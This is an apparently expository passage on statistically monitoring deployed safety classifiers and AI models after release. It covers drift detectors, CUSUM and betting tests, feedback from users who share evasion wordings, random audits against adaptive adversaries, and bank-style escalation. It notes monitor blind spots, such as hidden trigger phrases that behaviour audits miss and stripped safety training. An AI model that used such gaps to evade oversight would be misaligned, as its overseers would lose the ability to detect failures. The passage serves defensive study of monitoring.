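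The test of the monitor on Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier from Meta, used ten attack campaigns. Each campaign consisted of one category of harm that had been left out of the probes' training data. The attack's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items, and each campaign was repeated ten times with different random draws. The monitor signalled in all 100 runs. In the median run, it signalled when the attack's share had reached 11.5%, after about 7,300 items, some 420 of them from the attack. On clean traffic, it signalled in 14 of 90 runs (16%). All 90 runs used versions of a single stream, so this rate is less certain than the number of runs suggests.

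After an alarm, the operator in this scheme labels 300 items and refits the probes, which can also overrule the classifier. The repair passes if, on another 300 labelled items, the share of harmful items caught has fallen by no more than five percentage points from its level before the drift, and the share of harmless items blocked has risen by no more than five. With up to four rounds of labelling, 79 of 100 repairs passed, and without that limit, 87 did. A repair could pass without increasing the share of harmful items caught, which rose in only 44 of the 79 successful repairs. The median change was 1.4 points. In one episode, the system had caught 81% of harmful items before the drift, so these results come from much higher miss rates than the running example's 1%. Checking a repair to within a fraction of a percentage point would take far more than 300 labels.

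Five further experiments each included several campaigns in a row, and each successful repair added the latest attack to what the monitor treated as normal traffic. In two of the five, the last campaign never caused an alarm. Nobody labelled anything without an alarm, so Sandoval and Topcu could not tell whether those two campaigns had done harm.

The monitor's counts reflect the error rate only while the probes remain calibrated, and Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that drift can destroy that calibration. The method also needs access to the classifier's activations, which a company that rents a classifier through an online interface usually lacks. Sandoval and Topcu have not yet tried the method on drift in live traffic.

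### Changed scores are not lost accuracy

A simpler monitor checks only whether the distribution of scores has changed. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the two samples in the share of scores at or below any given value. The study covered four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift, with 800 runs. In 86.8% of the runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The average delay was 39.7 items with the 100-score window.

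These figures do not measure how well the monitor detects misses. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 mostly harmful ones, so the scores would have changed sharply even for a perfect classifier. Leong states that the study measures how well the monitor detects changed scores, not lost accuracy. A miss is a harmful item whose score is similar to that of a harmless item, so a sudden rise in misses can leave the distribution of scores almost unchanged.

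Small changes are also hard to detect. In a simulation, the monitor detected shifted items in at least 80% of runs only once they made up 20% of traffic. A CUSUM of the scores reached that detection rate when they made up 4%, after about 930 items. On the platform, misses make up 0.001% of traffic, so a doubling of the miss rate would be far too small for either method to detect.

Harmless changes in traffic can cause many false alarms. Leong first set the alarm limit using one collection of harmless prompts, which gave a false alarm rate of 4.3%. When the harmless traffic also included general chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the rate rose to 23.4%. Resetting the limit using the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. On the mixed traffic, the CUSUM's false alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run and hardly changed in another.

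Score monitors can still be useful when an attack makes up a large share of traffic. Sandoval and Topcu tested one on their ten campaigns, and it also signalled in all 100 runs. It signalled slightly later than their own monitor, at a median attack share of 13.4%, but had no false alarms in the 90 clean runs.

### When the classifier fails confidently

A change inside the system can make several of these methods fail at once. Some safety classifiers take as input a language model's embedding of a text, which is a list of numbers that represents it. If engineers update the language model but keep the old classifier, the numbers may no longer mean the same thing. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this with logistic-regression classifiers trained to recognise toxic comments. They added random noise to the embeddings, rescaled them to their original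 length and left the classifier unchanged. The AUC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Yet average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and confidence was above 80% for 72% of the errors.

The noise was probably larger than the paper suggests. The paper says the noise turns the embedding by about 1°, but its own formula gives about 31°, because independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, compared with an embedding length of 1. The paper also reports a collapse when every embedding moves by the same amount in the same direction. This is surprising, since such a move should add nearly the same amount to every score and so leave their order almost unchanged. Sahoo and colleagues say the amount of drift caused by real model updates is unknown. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can fail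 while remaining confident, but not that routine updates have this effect.

After such a failure, an operator who estimated accuracy from average confidence would get 73% when the true figure was 52%. Amoukou and colleagues' test could miss the failure. Their second model predicts errors from the inputs alone, so if the traffic stays the same, its predictions stay the same however badly the classifier now performs. Sandoval and Topcu's probes are logistic regressions on a model's activations, much like the classifiers that failed here, and an update could break them in the same way. Sandoval and Topcu refit the probes whenever they retrain the classifier, which avoids the problem but requires new labels. Leong's monitor might well raise an alarm, because the scores do change, but the operator would not know whether accuracy had changed too.

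Methods that use true labels from current traffic remain valid, including audits and a judge combined with a few labels. Seeds are the fastest check, because the operator can run them before an update goes live. Ten seeds would be enough to detect an update that raised the miss rate from the validated 1% to 50%. The classifier would miss at least two of them 98.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% if the rate were still 1%.

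## Miss rates that move because the system or its users adapt

Correct labels let an operator measure the miss rate in current traffic, but they do not keep that rate still. Users and engineers respond to a classifier, and their responses lead to an objection that applies to every test so far:

1. A validated level describes a classifier together with the traffic in its approval test.
2. In use, senders change the traffic in response to the classifier, and engineers change the classifier in response to the traffic.
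3. The hypothesis that the miss rate is still at its validated level may therefore no longer describe anything stable.

The first premise holds even for a frozen classifier, as the example of threats and frauds showed. The second may be a sign of success. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) cites the argument that an effective model ought to change the world around it, so a shift in its data can mean that it works. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 harmful items a day and misses 10 of them. If half of the 990 blocked items stop arriving because their senders give up, the miss rate rises from 1% to about 2%, although no more harm gets through than before.

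The conclusion is too sweeping, because a moving rate does not defeat every test. Much depends on whether the rate responds to earlier outcomes.

### Movement and feedback

Suppose the miss rate is 0.5% for the first 125 harmful items and 1.5% for the next 125, and neither rate depends on earlier misses. The average is 1%. The chance of six or more misses is 4.1%, the same as for a steady 1%, so the change in rate alone does not cause extra false alarms here.

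Now suppose the miss rate depends on earlier misses. It starts at 0.5% and stays there if the classifier catches all of the first 125 items. If it misses any, users share the wording that worked, and the miss rate for the next 125 items is 2.65%. The expected number of misses is still 2.5, but the chance of six or more rises to 14.1%. Binomial and chi-squared cutoffs both fail here because they assume the count varies no more than it would if outcomes were independent.

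A betting test keeps its guarantee under feedback, but only for the null hypothesis that, given the past, the chance of a miss never exceeds the promised level. Timans and colleagues also use this hypothesis. In the example, it becomes false as soon as the shared wording raises the chance to 2.65%, which happens in 47% of cases. A signal is then correct about the current risk, even though the average over all possible histories is 1%. The hypothesis about the running average is more lenient and remains true until 38 of the later items have arrived, because the low rate at the start offsets the later high rate.

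### How a running average dilutes a rise

The longer the good period, the more it can offset. If the rate is 1% for N items and then jumps to 3%, the running average after M more items is

(N × 1% + M × 3%) ÷ (N + M)

This reaches 2% when M equals N. An operator who labels 250 harmful items a year and has had four good years would have to wait another four years for that to happen.

An average can drop old data in several ways. The average of the last 250 items takes 125 items after a jump to reach 2%, however long the good period lasted. If the operator restarts the average every 1,000 items, the wait is at most 500 items, which occurs when the jump falls halfway between two restarts. The table below compares these delays with those of actual tests, again using evenly spaced misses.

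| Monitor | Delay after 1,000 items at 1% | Delay after 10,000 items at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Running average reaches 2% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Betting with λ = 2.02 signals | 933 | 7,233 |
| Window of the last 250 items has six misses | 167 | 167 |
| CUSUM with limit ln 20 signals | 200 | 200 |

Dilution also affects the betting test, but not the window or the CUSUM. Those two, however, eventually cause false alarms. An operator who checks the window after every item can expect a false alarm roughly every 2,700 items, about as often as with this CUSUM.

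### Users who learn what gets through

When users share ways to evade the classifier, the miss rate may rise in short bursts. Someone finds a wording that works, others copy it, engineers block it, and the search starts again. Suppose the miss rate is 5% for the last 100 of every 1,000 harmful items and 1% for the rest, which gives a long-run average of 1.4%. If the operator tolerates a rise of half a percentage point from 1%, the running average never exceeds the 1.5% limit, so a test of that average has no violation to detect.

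The CUSUM can detect some of these bursts. A typical burst contains five misses, which raise the total by about 3.6, enough to pass a limit of ln 20 (about 3) but not a limit of 5. An operator who raises the limit to avoid false alarms may overlook most bursts. An alarm here means that a bypass is in use or recently was, and the rate may be back at 1% by the time anyone investigates.

### A classifier that engineers retrain on its misses

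Engineers who retrain a classifier on the misses they find also change which model is being tested. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to models that keep updating themselves on incoming data. The null hypothesis is that the average risk of the successive models, each taken over the period when it was in use, never exceeds the original model's risk by more than the tolerance.

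The limit on false alarms still holds after this change, but an alarm no longer describes the current model's miss rate. Suppose a classifier misses 3% of its first 1,000 harmful items, and retraining then brings the rate back down to 1%. The running average stays above 1.5% for another 3,000 items, so the alarm may come after engineers have fixed the fault.

In their experiments, Schirmer and colleagues had no labels for new data and used the model's uncertainty instead. After every update, they recalculated the cutoff for high uncertainty on the same 1,000 labelled examples. On heavily corrupted images, the test signalled within 25 steps for every updating method they tried. They also made one method fail by setting its learning rate so high that the model soon gave every image the same label. The test signalled shortly afterwards. They warn that the test's delays may still be too long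 where late detection has serious consequences.

Retraining can also hide a change in traffic. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied forecasting models with an added layer that learned from recent errors. After they introduced a lasting change in the data, a change detector signalled within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it used the frozen model's errors, and in none when it used the errors of the updated forecasts. The alarms and the absence of alarms on the updated forecasts were both correct, because the data had changed and the added layer had quickly adapted to the change. An operator can track both the traffic and the deployed classifier's performance by running a frozen copy of the approved classifier on the same labelled items. If only the copy's miss rate rises, the traffic has become harder and retraining has so far kept up.

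Reusing data can break the false-alarm guarantee. Each forecast in Han and colleagues' study covered 96 time steps, so the data for judging two consecutive forecasts shared 95 of 96 values. They simulated this overlap with a scoring rule that never changed. A betting test that should have signalled in at most about 3 of 60 runs signalled in 58 or 59. With fresh data for every forecast, it signalled in 2 or 3. An operator who bet on the miss rate of the last 96 items after every new item would make the same mistake, because each miss would count in 96 bets.

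The probes that Sandoval and Topcu use to detect drift can also overrule the classifier, so an error in the probes can make both the drift monitor and the correction fail.

### A threshold that moves after an alarm

An operator may lower the threshold after an alarm, then raise it again after complaints about false positives. After either change, the validated miss rate no longer applies, because it was measured at the old threshold. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold and the miss rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. If attackers then adapt and the rate triples to 1.5%, the exact test of 250 items against the old 1% rate detects the increase only 17.6% of the time. To detect drift from the new rate, the operator needs a new baseline.

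Timans and colleagues monitor many candidate thresholds at once, running a betting test for each and discarding a threshold when its test's wealth reaches the limit. If none remains, changing the threshold will not solve the problem, and the model itself needs an update. The guarantee holds for each threshold over time, but not for an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold currently has the best record, because some of those records are good only by luck.

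The operator can instead run one test on the misses of whichever threshold is in force. The betting argument still applies however often the threshold changes, as long as each choice of threshold uses only past data. An alarm indicates that the system exceeded the promised rate at some point, but does not show which threshold was responsible. Restarting the test after every alarm weakens the guarantee, because each restart allows another 5% chance of a false alarm.

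### Predictions that change the outcome

Acting on a prediction can prevent the event that would have shown whether it was right. If a model predicts a complication, a doctor treats the patient for it, and no complication follows, the model may have been wrong or the treatment may have worked.

If the operator of a screening classifier learns that an item was harmful only from its consequences, the operator can't count the harmful items that the classifier blocks. Suppose 100 messages would have cheated someone out of money, and the classifier blocks 99. The operator sees one loss, from the message that got through, and calculates a miss rate of 100% instead of 1%. Labelling messages by their text avoids this, because a blocked scam is still recognisable as a scam.

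Jean Feng, of the University of California, San Francisco, has led two studies of this problem in medicine. The first, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, includes the simulation described earlier, in which a monitor of overall errors raised far too many false alarms. It proposes monitoring only untreated patients and comparing their outcomes with their predicted risks. About one in five untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the complication, no matter how many other patients the doctors treated.

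This comparison is valid under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction, the choice of treatment is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The second allows doctors to use information that the model lacks, provided the resulting bias stays constant over time. Neither condition is easy to check from the data. In a simulation that violated the second condition just as the model deteriorated, the chance of detection fell by 30%.

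Feng's team used a CUSUM that re-estimates the model's normal performance as data arrive. With a large enough initial sample, its false alarm rate approached the intended 10%. When models were continually retrained on unchanging data, the rate depended on how well their predictions stayed calibrated. It was close to 10% for a logistic regression but 19% for a more flexible, imperfectly calibrated model.

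Retraining a model can delay or prevent a drift alarm. When the simulated relationship between risk factors and outcomes weakened by 80%, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. When it weakened by half, retraining often repaired the model before there was enough evidence for an alarm, and fewer than half of the runs gave one. The team keeps the data for retraining and monitoring separate, because otherwise the outcomes being tested would also affect the model's later predictions.

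Doctors' trust in the model can also reduce a test's power. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. If the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, detection took much longer because few of those patients went untreated. The study suggests withholding the model's predictions for some randomly chosen patients where this is ethical.

The team also applied the monitor to records of 2,434 surgical patients and a model that predicts nausea after surgery. They trained the model on data up to May 2019, froze it and began monitoring that December. With a 20% limit on false alarms, the monitor signalled in late 2020, and its total had begun to climb that May. The hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, so the alarm did not identify the cause. A version that retrained after every ten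 patients gave no alarm, but its monitoring started only in October 2020, well after the apparent change, so the two results are not directly comparable.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) concerns a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a doctor either schedules a follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one. If appointments prevent some returns, fewer of the model's high-risk predictions will come true, and the model will seem less accurate than it is.

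Feng and colleagues compared three criteria for the model:

- Its high-risk and low-risk predictions should come true often enough on average.
- They should come true often enough within each of several groups of patients.
- Its predicted risks should not be overconfident for any group.

They tested each criterion with data from doctors' ordinary decisions and with data from partly randomised ones, which gave six procedures. A seventh ignored the effect of treatment. They ran all seven in twelve simulated settings, which differed in how much the risk changed, which patients it changed for and which treatment it changed under. The adjusted procedures had a false alarm limit of 10% over 4,000 patients.

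The procedure that ignored treatment was the fastest when the change affected all patients, partly because the follow-up appointments had already made the model look worse, but it was among the slowest in other settings. Among the adjusted procedures, the third criterion consistently had the most power, although an alarm under it may only mean that the model was badly calibrated from the start. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments. It slowed detection when the change affected patients without them, because doctors' ordinary decisions produced more patients without appointments to observe than randomisation did.

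When outcomes depend on treatment, the false-alarm guarantee holds only under assumptions about how people use the predictions. The test's power depends on how many untreated cases remain where the model has deteriorated.

### Re-running a fixed test set

In all four cases, a change in the measured rate may come from the system or from the traffic. A fixed set of labelled items, like the unchanging seeds described earlier, can help distinguish the two. If the miss rate is still 1% on the fixed set but 3% on live traffic, the traffic has changed. If it has risen to 3% on both, the system has changed, and the traffic may have changed too.

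Many classifiers always give the same verdict on the same item. For these, a single different verdict proves that something has changed, and statistics are needed only to judge whether the change is for the worse. Suppose the approved classifier missed 10 of 1,000 harmful items and the current one misses 20 of the same 1,000. Comparing the two totals as separate samples gives a p-value of about 3%. The evidence is stronger if the operator also checks which verdicts changed and finds 12 new misses and 2 new catches. If the current classifier were no worse, each changed verdict would be equally likely to be a new miss or a new catch, and the chance of at least 12 new misses among the 14 changes would be 0.6%.

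A language model's answers usually vary even when the model has not changed, so the comparison needs a statistical test. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sends the same prompts to the approved model and the current one and scores every answer, for example for toxicity. It uses a small neural network, trained only on earlier scores, to bet that the two models' scores differ. The test signals a change when the wealth accumulated from these bets reaches 20. To allow a tolerance of ε, the test divides the wealth by e^ε after each pair of answers, so that small differences do not increase it on average.

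Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models in stages, producing ten damaged versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least damaged versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, in almost 80% of runs. It needed only hundreds of prompts to detect larger changes. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

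An alarm from this test means only that behaviour has changed, for better or worse. In another experiment, the test nearly always signalled within 100 samples when a second model translated much better than the first. An operator who cares about misses therefore has to check the direction of the change. Richter and colleagues note that the test is not designed to find highly isolated changes, such as behaviour set off by a hidden trigger phrase that ordinary prompts never contain. The test also needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, which may not exist for something like deception.

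Fixed sets also go out of date because, like seeds, they cannot represent new kinds of harm. If new kinds of harmful traffic replace 5% of the remaining original traffic each month, then after a year 46% of harmful traffic is of kinds that the set does not contain.

Engineers can spoil a test set even faster by training on it. If they add the ten items the classifier missed to the training data, the measured miss rate may fall to zero on the next run without any improvement on live traffic. One compromise is to keep part of the set unchanged and secret, for comparisons over time, and regularly add a new part from recent traffic.

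### The case for random audits

Unpredictable audits of live traffic partly address the original objection. Suppose that after each item arrives, the operator uses a private random draw to decide whether to label it, with a 1% chance of doing so. Every miss then has the same chance of being labeled, whatever its sender has learned from earlier audits, so the weighted estimate described earlier stays unbiased even if attackers change tactics after every result.

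*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) examines how far this protection goes. It considers an adversary who submits items one at a time, sees whether each enters the sample, and tries to make the sample unrepresentative. In the simplest attack, the items are numbers between 0 and 1, and the adversary makes each new number larger than every number the sampler has kept and smaller than every number it has skipped. The sample then consists of exactly the smallest numbers in the stream, so its median is far from the stream's median. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a similar attack on samples of a fixed size.

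The attack depends on a practically unlimited supply of different values, because each step halves the remaining range. It does not work against a sample that is large enough for a limited list of groups, such as misses within each category of harm. Let R be the number of groups on the list, ε the largest acceptable error in any group's share, and δ the acceptable chance of a larger error. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a random sample of fixed size k is then representative against any such adversary if

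k ≥ 2 × [ln R + ln(2 ÷ δ)] ÷ ε²

With an error of five percentage points and δ = 5%, one group requires 2,952 labeled items and a thousand groups require 8,478, less than three times as many. But an error of five points is useless for a miss rate of 1%, and reducing it to half a point multiplies the sample by 100, to about 295,000 items for a single group. The formula shows that random sampling can in principle still work despite adaptation, but it is too conservative for choosing the size of a real audit.

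Random sampling ensures that the sample resembles the traffic people actually sent, but next week's traffic may differ. The guarantee fails if attackers can predict which items will be selected. For example, an operator who always labels the first 250 harmful items of the month learns nothing about an attack that starts after the 250th. Randomness also doesn't make rare misses easier to find or help a labeller recognise an unfamiliar kind of harm.

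## What should follow an alarm

An operator should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, because a team that has just seen a bad result will be tempted to explain it away. Bank supervisors agreed on such a plan in 1996.

### How supervisors respond to exceptions

A bank that uses its own model multiplies the model's risk figure by a factor to find how much capital it needs. The factor depends on the number of exceptions in the past 250 trading days. The table gives the factors from the Basel Committee's 1996 framework and its current rules.

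| Exceptions in 250 days | Factor in 1996 | Factor now |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 (green) | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 (amber) | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 (amber) | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 (amber) | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 (amber) | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 (amber) | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more (red) | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The starting factor has halved, but the increases are nearly the same in proportion, from 13% for five exceptions to 33% for ten. The Committee wanted each increase to restore coverage to roughly the promised 99%. With five exceptions in 250 days, the bank's VaR appears to cover only 98% of days. For a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times the 98th, so restoring the coverage means raising the original factor of 3 to about 3.4.

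An operator could similarly lower a classifier's threshold until the estimated miss rate is back at 1%. With five misses in 250 items, the new threshold would have to be low enough to catch two or three of the five. Because that threshold would depend on the scores of so few items, the operator should label more items before relying on it.

Supervisors have some discretion in the amber zone. The 1996 framework put the burden of proof on the bank, which could avoid the increase in its capital requirement by showing that its model was sound. In the red zone the increase is automatic, and the supervisor may also forbid the model. The Committee allowed one rare excuse, for when a sudden change in markets causes many exceptions for a single reason. Similarly, ten of a classifier's misses may all come from one shared bypass.

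The Committee also asked banks to explain every exception and sorted the explanations into four groups. The last column adds a possible counterpart for a classifier.

| Cause | Example at a bank | Supervisor's response | Example for a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty system | The bank misreports an overseas office's positions | Raise the factor, order a review, and in severe cases forbid the model | Software cuts off long messages before the classifier reads them |
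| Imprecise model | The model leaves out a relevant price difference | Raise the factor | The training data contained little text in one language |
| Bad luck or unexpected markets | Volatility jumps | Accept that this will sometimes happen | A new slang term appears |
| Trading during the day | The bank takes on a losing position after calculating VaR | Consider raising the factor | A user edits a post after the classifier has screened it |

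Sorting misses this way helps an operator choose a repair, but every miss still counts toward the total. A team can plausibly blame bad luck for each of nine misses, yet an unchanged classifier produces nine or more only 0.1% of the time. New slang is also a weaker excuse for an operator than volatility is for a bank, because the harmful items still reach people.

### A graded response for a classifier

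An operator can label more items, lower the threshold, send doubtful items to human reviewers, or withdraw the product that the classifier protects.

Labelling more items is usually the cheapest first step. Suppose the operator labels 250 new items after finding five or more misses in the first 250, and declares a rise only if the second batch also has at least five. The false alarm rate is then 10.8% × 10.8%, or 1.2%, and the chance of detecting a tripled miss rate is 76.0%. A single batch with a cutoff of six has almost the same power (76.3%) but a false alarm rate of 4.1%. While the miss rate is unchanged, the second batch adds an average of only 27 labels per check. The second batch also delays the decision and lowers the chance of detecting a doubled miss rate to 31.5%, compared with 38.4% for the single batch with a cutoff of six.

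A lower threshold or human review can reduce harm immediately. On the platform described earlier, 10,000 of the items that the classifier passes each day score just below the threshold, and these include eight of the day's ten misses. Blocking all 10,000 would stop those eight misses but also block 9,992 harmless items. Reviewers could separate them, but at 30 seconds an item they would need 83 hours a day. Neither response would stop harmful wording that the classifier scores close to zero. To stop that, engineers need to write a specific rule or retrain the system on newly labelled items, as Sandoval and Topcu did after each alarm. After any such change, later checks need a new baseline.

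A bank that loses permission to use its model falls back on a standard formula. But switching off a classifier would let everything through, so the operator has to close the feature that the classifier protects or replace the classifier with something cruder.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a similar set of decisions for AI systems: deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate or stop. Nobody has yet tested whether the scheme improves decisions, but two of its rules address common mistakes. First, when serious harm is possible and the evidence is inadequate, limiting a system to a small share of users is not enough, because the system can still harm them. Second, human review counts as a safeguard only if someone has measured how well reviewers catch planted errors under a realistic workload.

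Part of the response can be automatic. *Reliability-Aware ETF Tail-Risk Monitoring* (Zhong and Wu, 2026) forecast a 5% value at risk (VaR), the loss that should be exceeded 5% of the time, for six investment funds. It made the forecast more cautious when the data looked faulty or the model seemed unreliable. This lowered the share of forecasts that were exceeded from 5.80% to 4.35%. Kupiec's test rejected both rates, the first as too high and the second as too low. A simpler rule, which used either the model's forecast or a 63-day historical VaR, whichever was more cautious, achieved most of the reduction, to 4.64%. A classifier threshold that tightens automatically could likewise overshoot and wrongly flag more harmless users.

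### Setting the zones from costs

The number of misses that should trigger a response depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let F be the cost of responding when the miss rate has not risen, and L the cost of failing to respond when it has. If the operator thinks that the rate has risen with probability q, responding is cheaper on average when

q × L > (1 − q) × F

Dividing both sides by (1 − q) × L shows that the odds of a rise, q ÷ (1 − q), must exceed F ÷ L. These equal the odds before the check multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the observed count.

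Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rate has tripled from 1% to 3% since the last check, and a 90% chance that it has not changed. The odds of a tripled rate before the check are then 1 to 9, so the operator should respond when the likelihood ratio exceeds 9 × F ÷ L. Four misses in 250 give a ratio of about 0.5, and each further miss roughly triples it.

The estimates of harm can be rough. On the platform described earlier, a tripled failure rate lets through 600 extra harmful items before the next monthly check. If a stricter threshold would stop all 600 when it is needed, and do as much damage in that month as 300 missed items when it is not, F ÷ L is 300/600, or 1/2. The other ratios in the table are also hypothetical.

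| Response | F ÷ L | Likelihood ratio needed | Respond at (misses in 250) | Chance that the rate has tripled, at that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label more items | 1/20 | 0.45 | 4 | 6% |
| Lower the threshold | 1/2 | 4.5 | 6 | 36% |
| Add human review | 1 | 9 | 7 | 63% |
| Withdraw the product | 10 | 90 | 9 | 94% |

Extra labelling is worthwhile at four misses, inside the Committee's green zone, because it is a small burden compared with overlooking a rise. Withdrawal requires near certainty of a rise in this example, but a classifier that screens for weapons instructions has a much larger L, which would lower every cutoff. The cutoffs also depend on how likely a rise was before the check. If that chance is 1% instead of 10%, the cutoffs become 6, 9, 9 and 11 misses.

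The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, also ties controls to consequences in its November 2026 framework for examiners. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes four illustrative risk tiers, with tighter controls for higher tiers. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

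### Watching many categories

An operator who monitors 20 categories of harm separately will get many false alarms. With 250 harmful items in each category and a cutoff of six misses, the chance of at least one false alarm per round of checks is 57%, assuming the categories are independent.

The operator can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% false alarm allowance among the categories, as in the earlier example of monthly checks. Each of the 20 categories gets 0.25%, which raises the cutoff from six misses to nine. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 2.1%, even if the categories are related.

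The correction greatly reduces power. The chance of detecting a tripled rate in a given category falls from 76.3% to 33.7%, and the chance of detecting a doubled rate falls from 38.4% to 6.6%. Reaching 80% power to detect a tripling takes about 570 items per category, compared with about 300 for a single test.

A remedy that needs fewer labels is to test a second batch. Suppose the operator keeps the cutoff at six misses, labels 250 new items in any category that reaches it, and responds only if the second batch also has at least six. The chance of a false alarm in any category is then about 3.3%, and the power against a tripled rate is 58%. If no category has changed, the second round adds an average of about 200 labels in total to the 5,000 in the first.

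The operator can also divide the false alarm allowance unequally among the categories. Keeping the cutoff at six for the most dangerous category uses 4.1 percentage points of the 5%. A cutoff of ten for the other 19 categories uses another 0.5 points in total, but lowers the test's power to detect a tripled failure rate in any given one of them to 22.1%.

Banks have a similar problem with their trading desks, which the Basel Committee tests separately. A desk must switch to the standard formula if it has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR in a year, or reaches a separate limit for its 97.5% VaR. An accurate model would exceed the first limit about twice in a million years. But a desk whose exception rate has tripled would exceed it in only 4.0% of years, so the limit removes only very poor models.

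### Who decides what counts as a miss

A bank must hold extra capital for its exceptions, but it also calculates the profits and losses that determine how many it has. In 1996 the Basle Committee warned that including steady fee income in the daily result could mask problems with a bank's risk model. Under the current rules, banks exclude fees and count exceptions twice, once from actual results and once from the results they would have had with the previous day's positions. The larger count applies. A day with missing data counts as an exception. A bank may disregard an exception only if it already holds enough separate capital for the risk that caused the loss and the supervisor does not object.

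Operators have the same conflict of interest. A recorded miss can lead to more audits, a stricter threshold and customer complaints, and the operator's own staff may decide whether the item was harmful enough to count. If they dismiss one miss in three as borderline, a tripled miss rate looks like a doubled one, and the chance of a signal falls from 76.3% to 38.4%. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) records similar concerns from workshops at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Participants pointed to a lack of incentives to report incidents, and one asked how anyone could trust companies' monitoring of their own compliance.

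Independent labelling makes it much harder to undercount misses. Someone outside the team draws the sample, and the labellers apply a definition of harm that the operator fixed before the check. They see blocked and passed items mixed together, without the classifier's verdicts, so they do not know which items would count as misses if labelled harmful. If the operator disputes a label, a third party decides. The third party should also recheck a sample of undisputed labels, because reviewing only the misses that the operator disputes can only lower the count.

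The banks' rule of counting missing data as misses would also discourage an operator from losing inconvenient labels, but it is harsh at low miss rates. If two of 250 labels are missing, four real misses are enough to trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate rises from 4.1% to about 24%.

Srivastava distinguishes four levels of independence, from the team that runs the system to an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. A labelling company that hopes for another contract would not reach the top level. Independent labellers can still make mistakes, so the operator has to measure their errors.

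### What official guidance asks for

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models with SR 26-2. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, for instance by backtesting. If errors persist beyond the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to force changes. It sets no numerical thresholds, and a bank will not face criticism merely for departing from it.

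A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" but keeps other AI models in scope. The guidance therefore applies to a bank's conventional fraud classifier, but probably not to a classifier that prompts a generative language model. The OCC said at the time that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Its November framework addresses both. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework imposes no new requirements, but examiners may consider whether a bank tests its controls and can suspend an AI system or reverse its harmful actions.

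NIST's report on monitoring, AI 800-4, also sets no requirements. In it, Rao and colleagues list problems that practitioners raised at three workshops in 2025 or that appeared in 87 papers. Practitioners lacked trusted standards and reliable labels, and wanted agreed limits on how far performance may deviate before someone acts. Some did not know what to do after a monitor found an anomaly, or who was responsible for fixing it.

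In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. They recommend hypothesis tests with stated error rates that compare current performance either with performance at approval, allowing a tolerance set in advance, or with a fixed minimum. Their proposal covers predictive models, such as diagnostic tools, but not generative ones.

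The plan proposed by Dolin and colleagues first tests whether the data have changed, and tests performance only if they have. For a screening classifier, this order could hide a serious failure. If a faulty software update raises the miss rate while the traffic stays the same, the first test has no change to detect and the performance test never runs. An operator should therefore test the miss rate on a regular schedule, even when the traffic seems unchanged. Dolin and colleagues also reject one family of alternatives because hospital data are rarely exchangeable, but the tests they recommend make an even stronger assumption, that the data at each point in time are independent and come from a single distribution.
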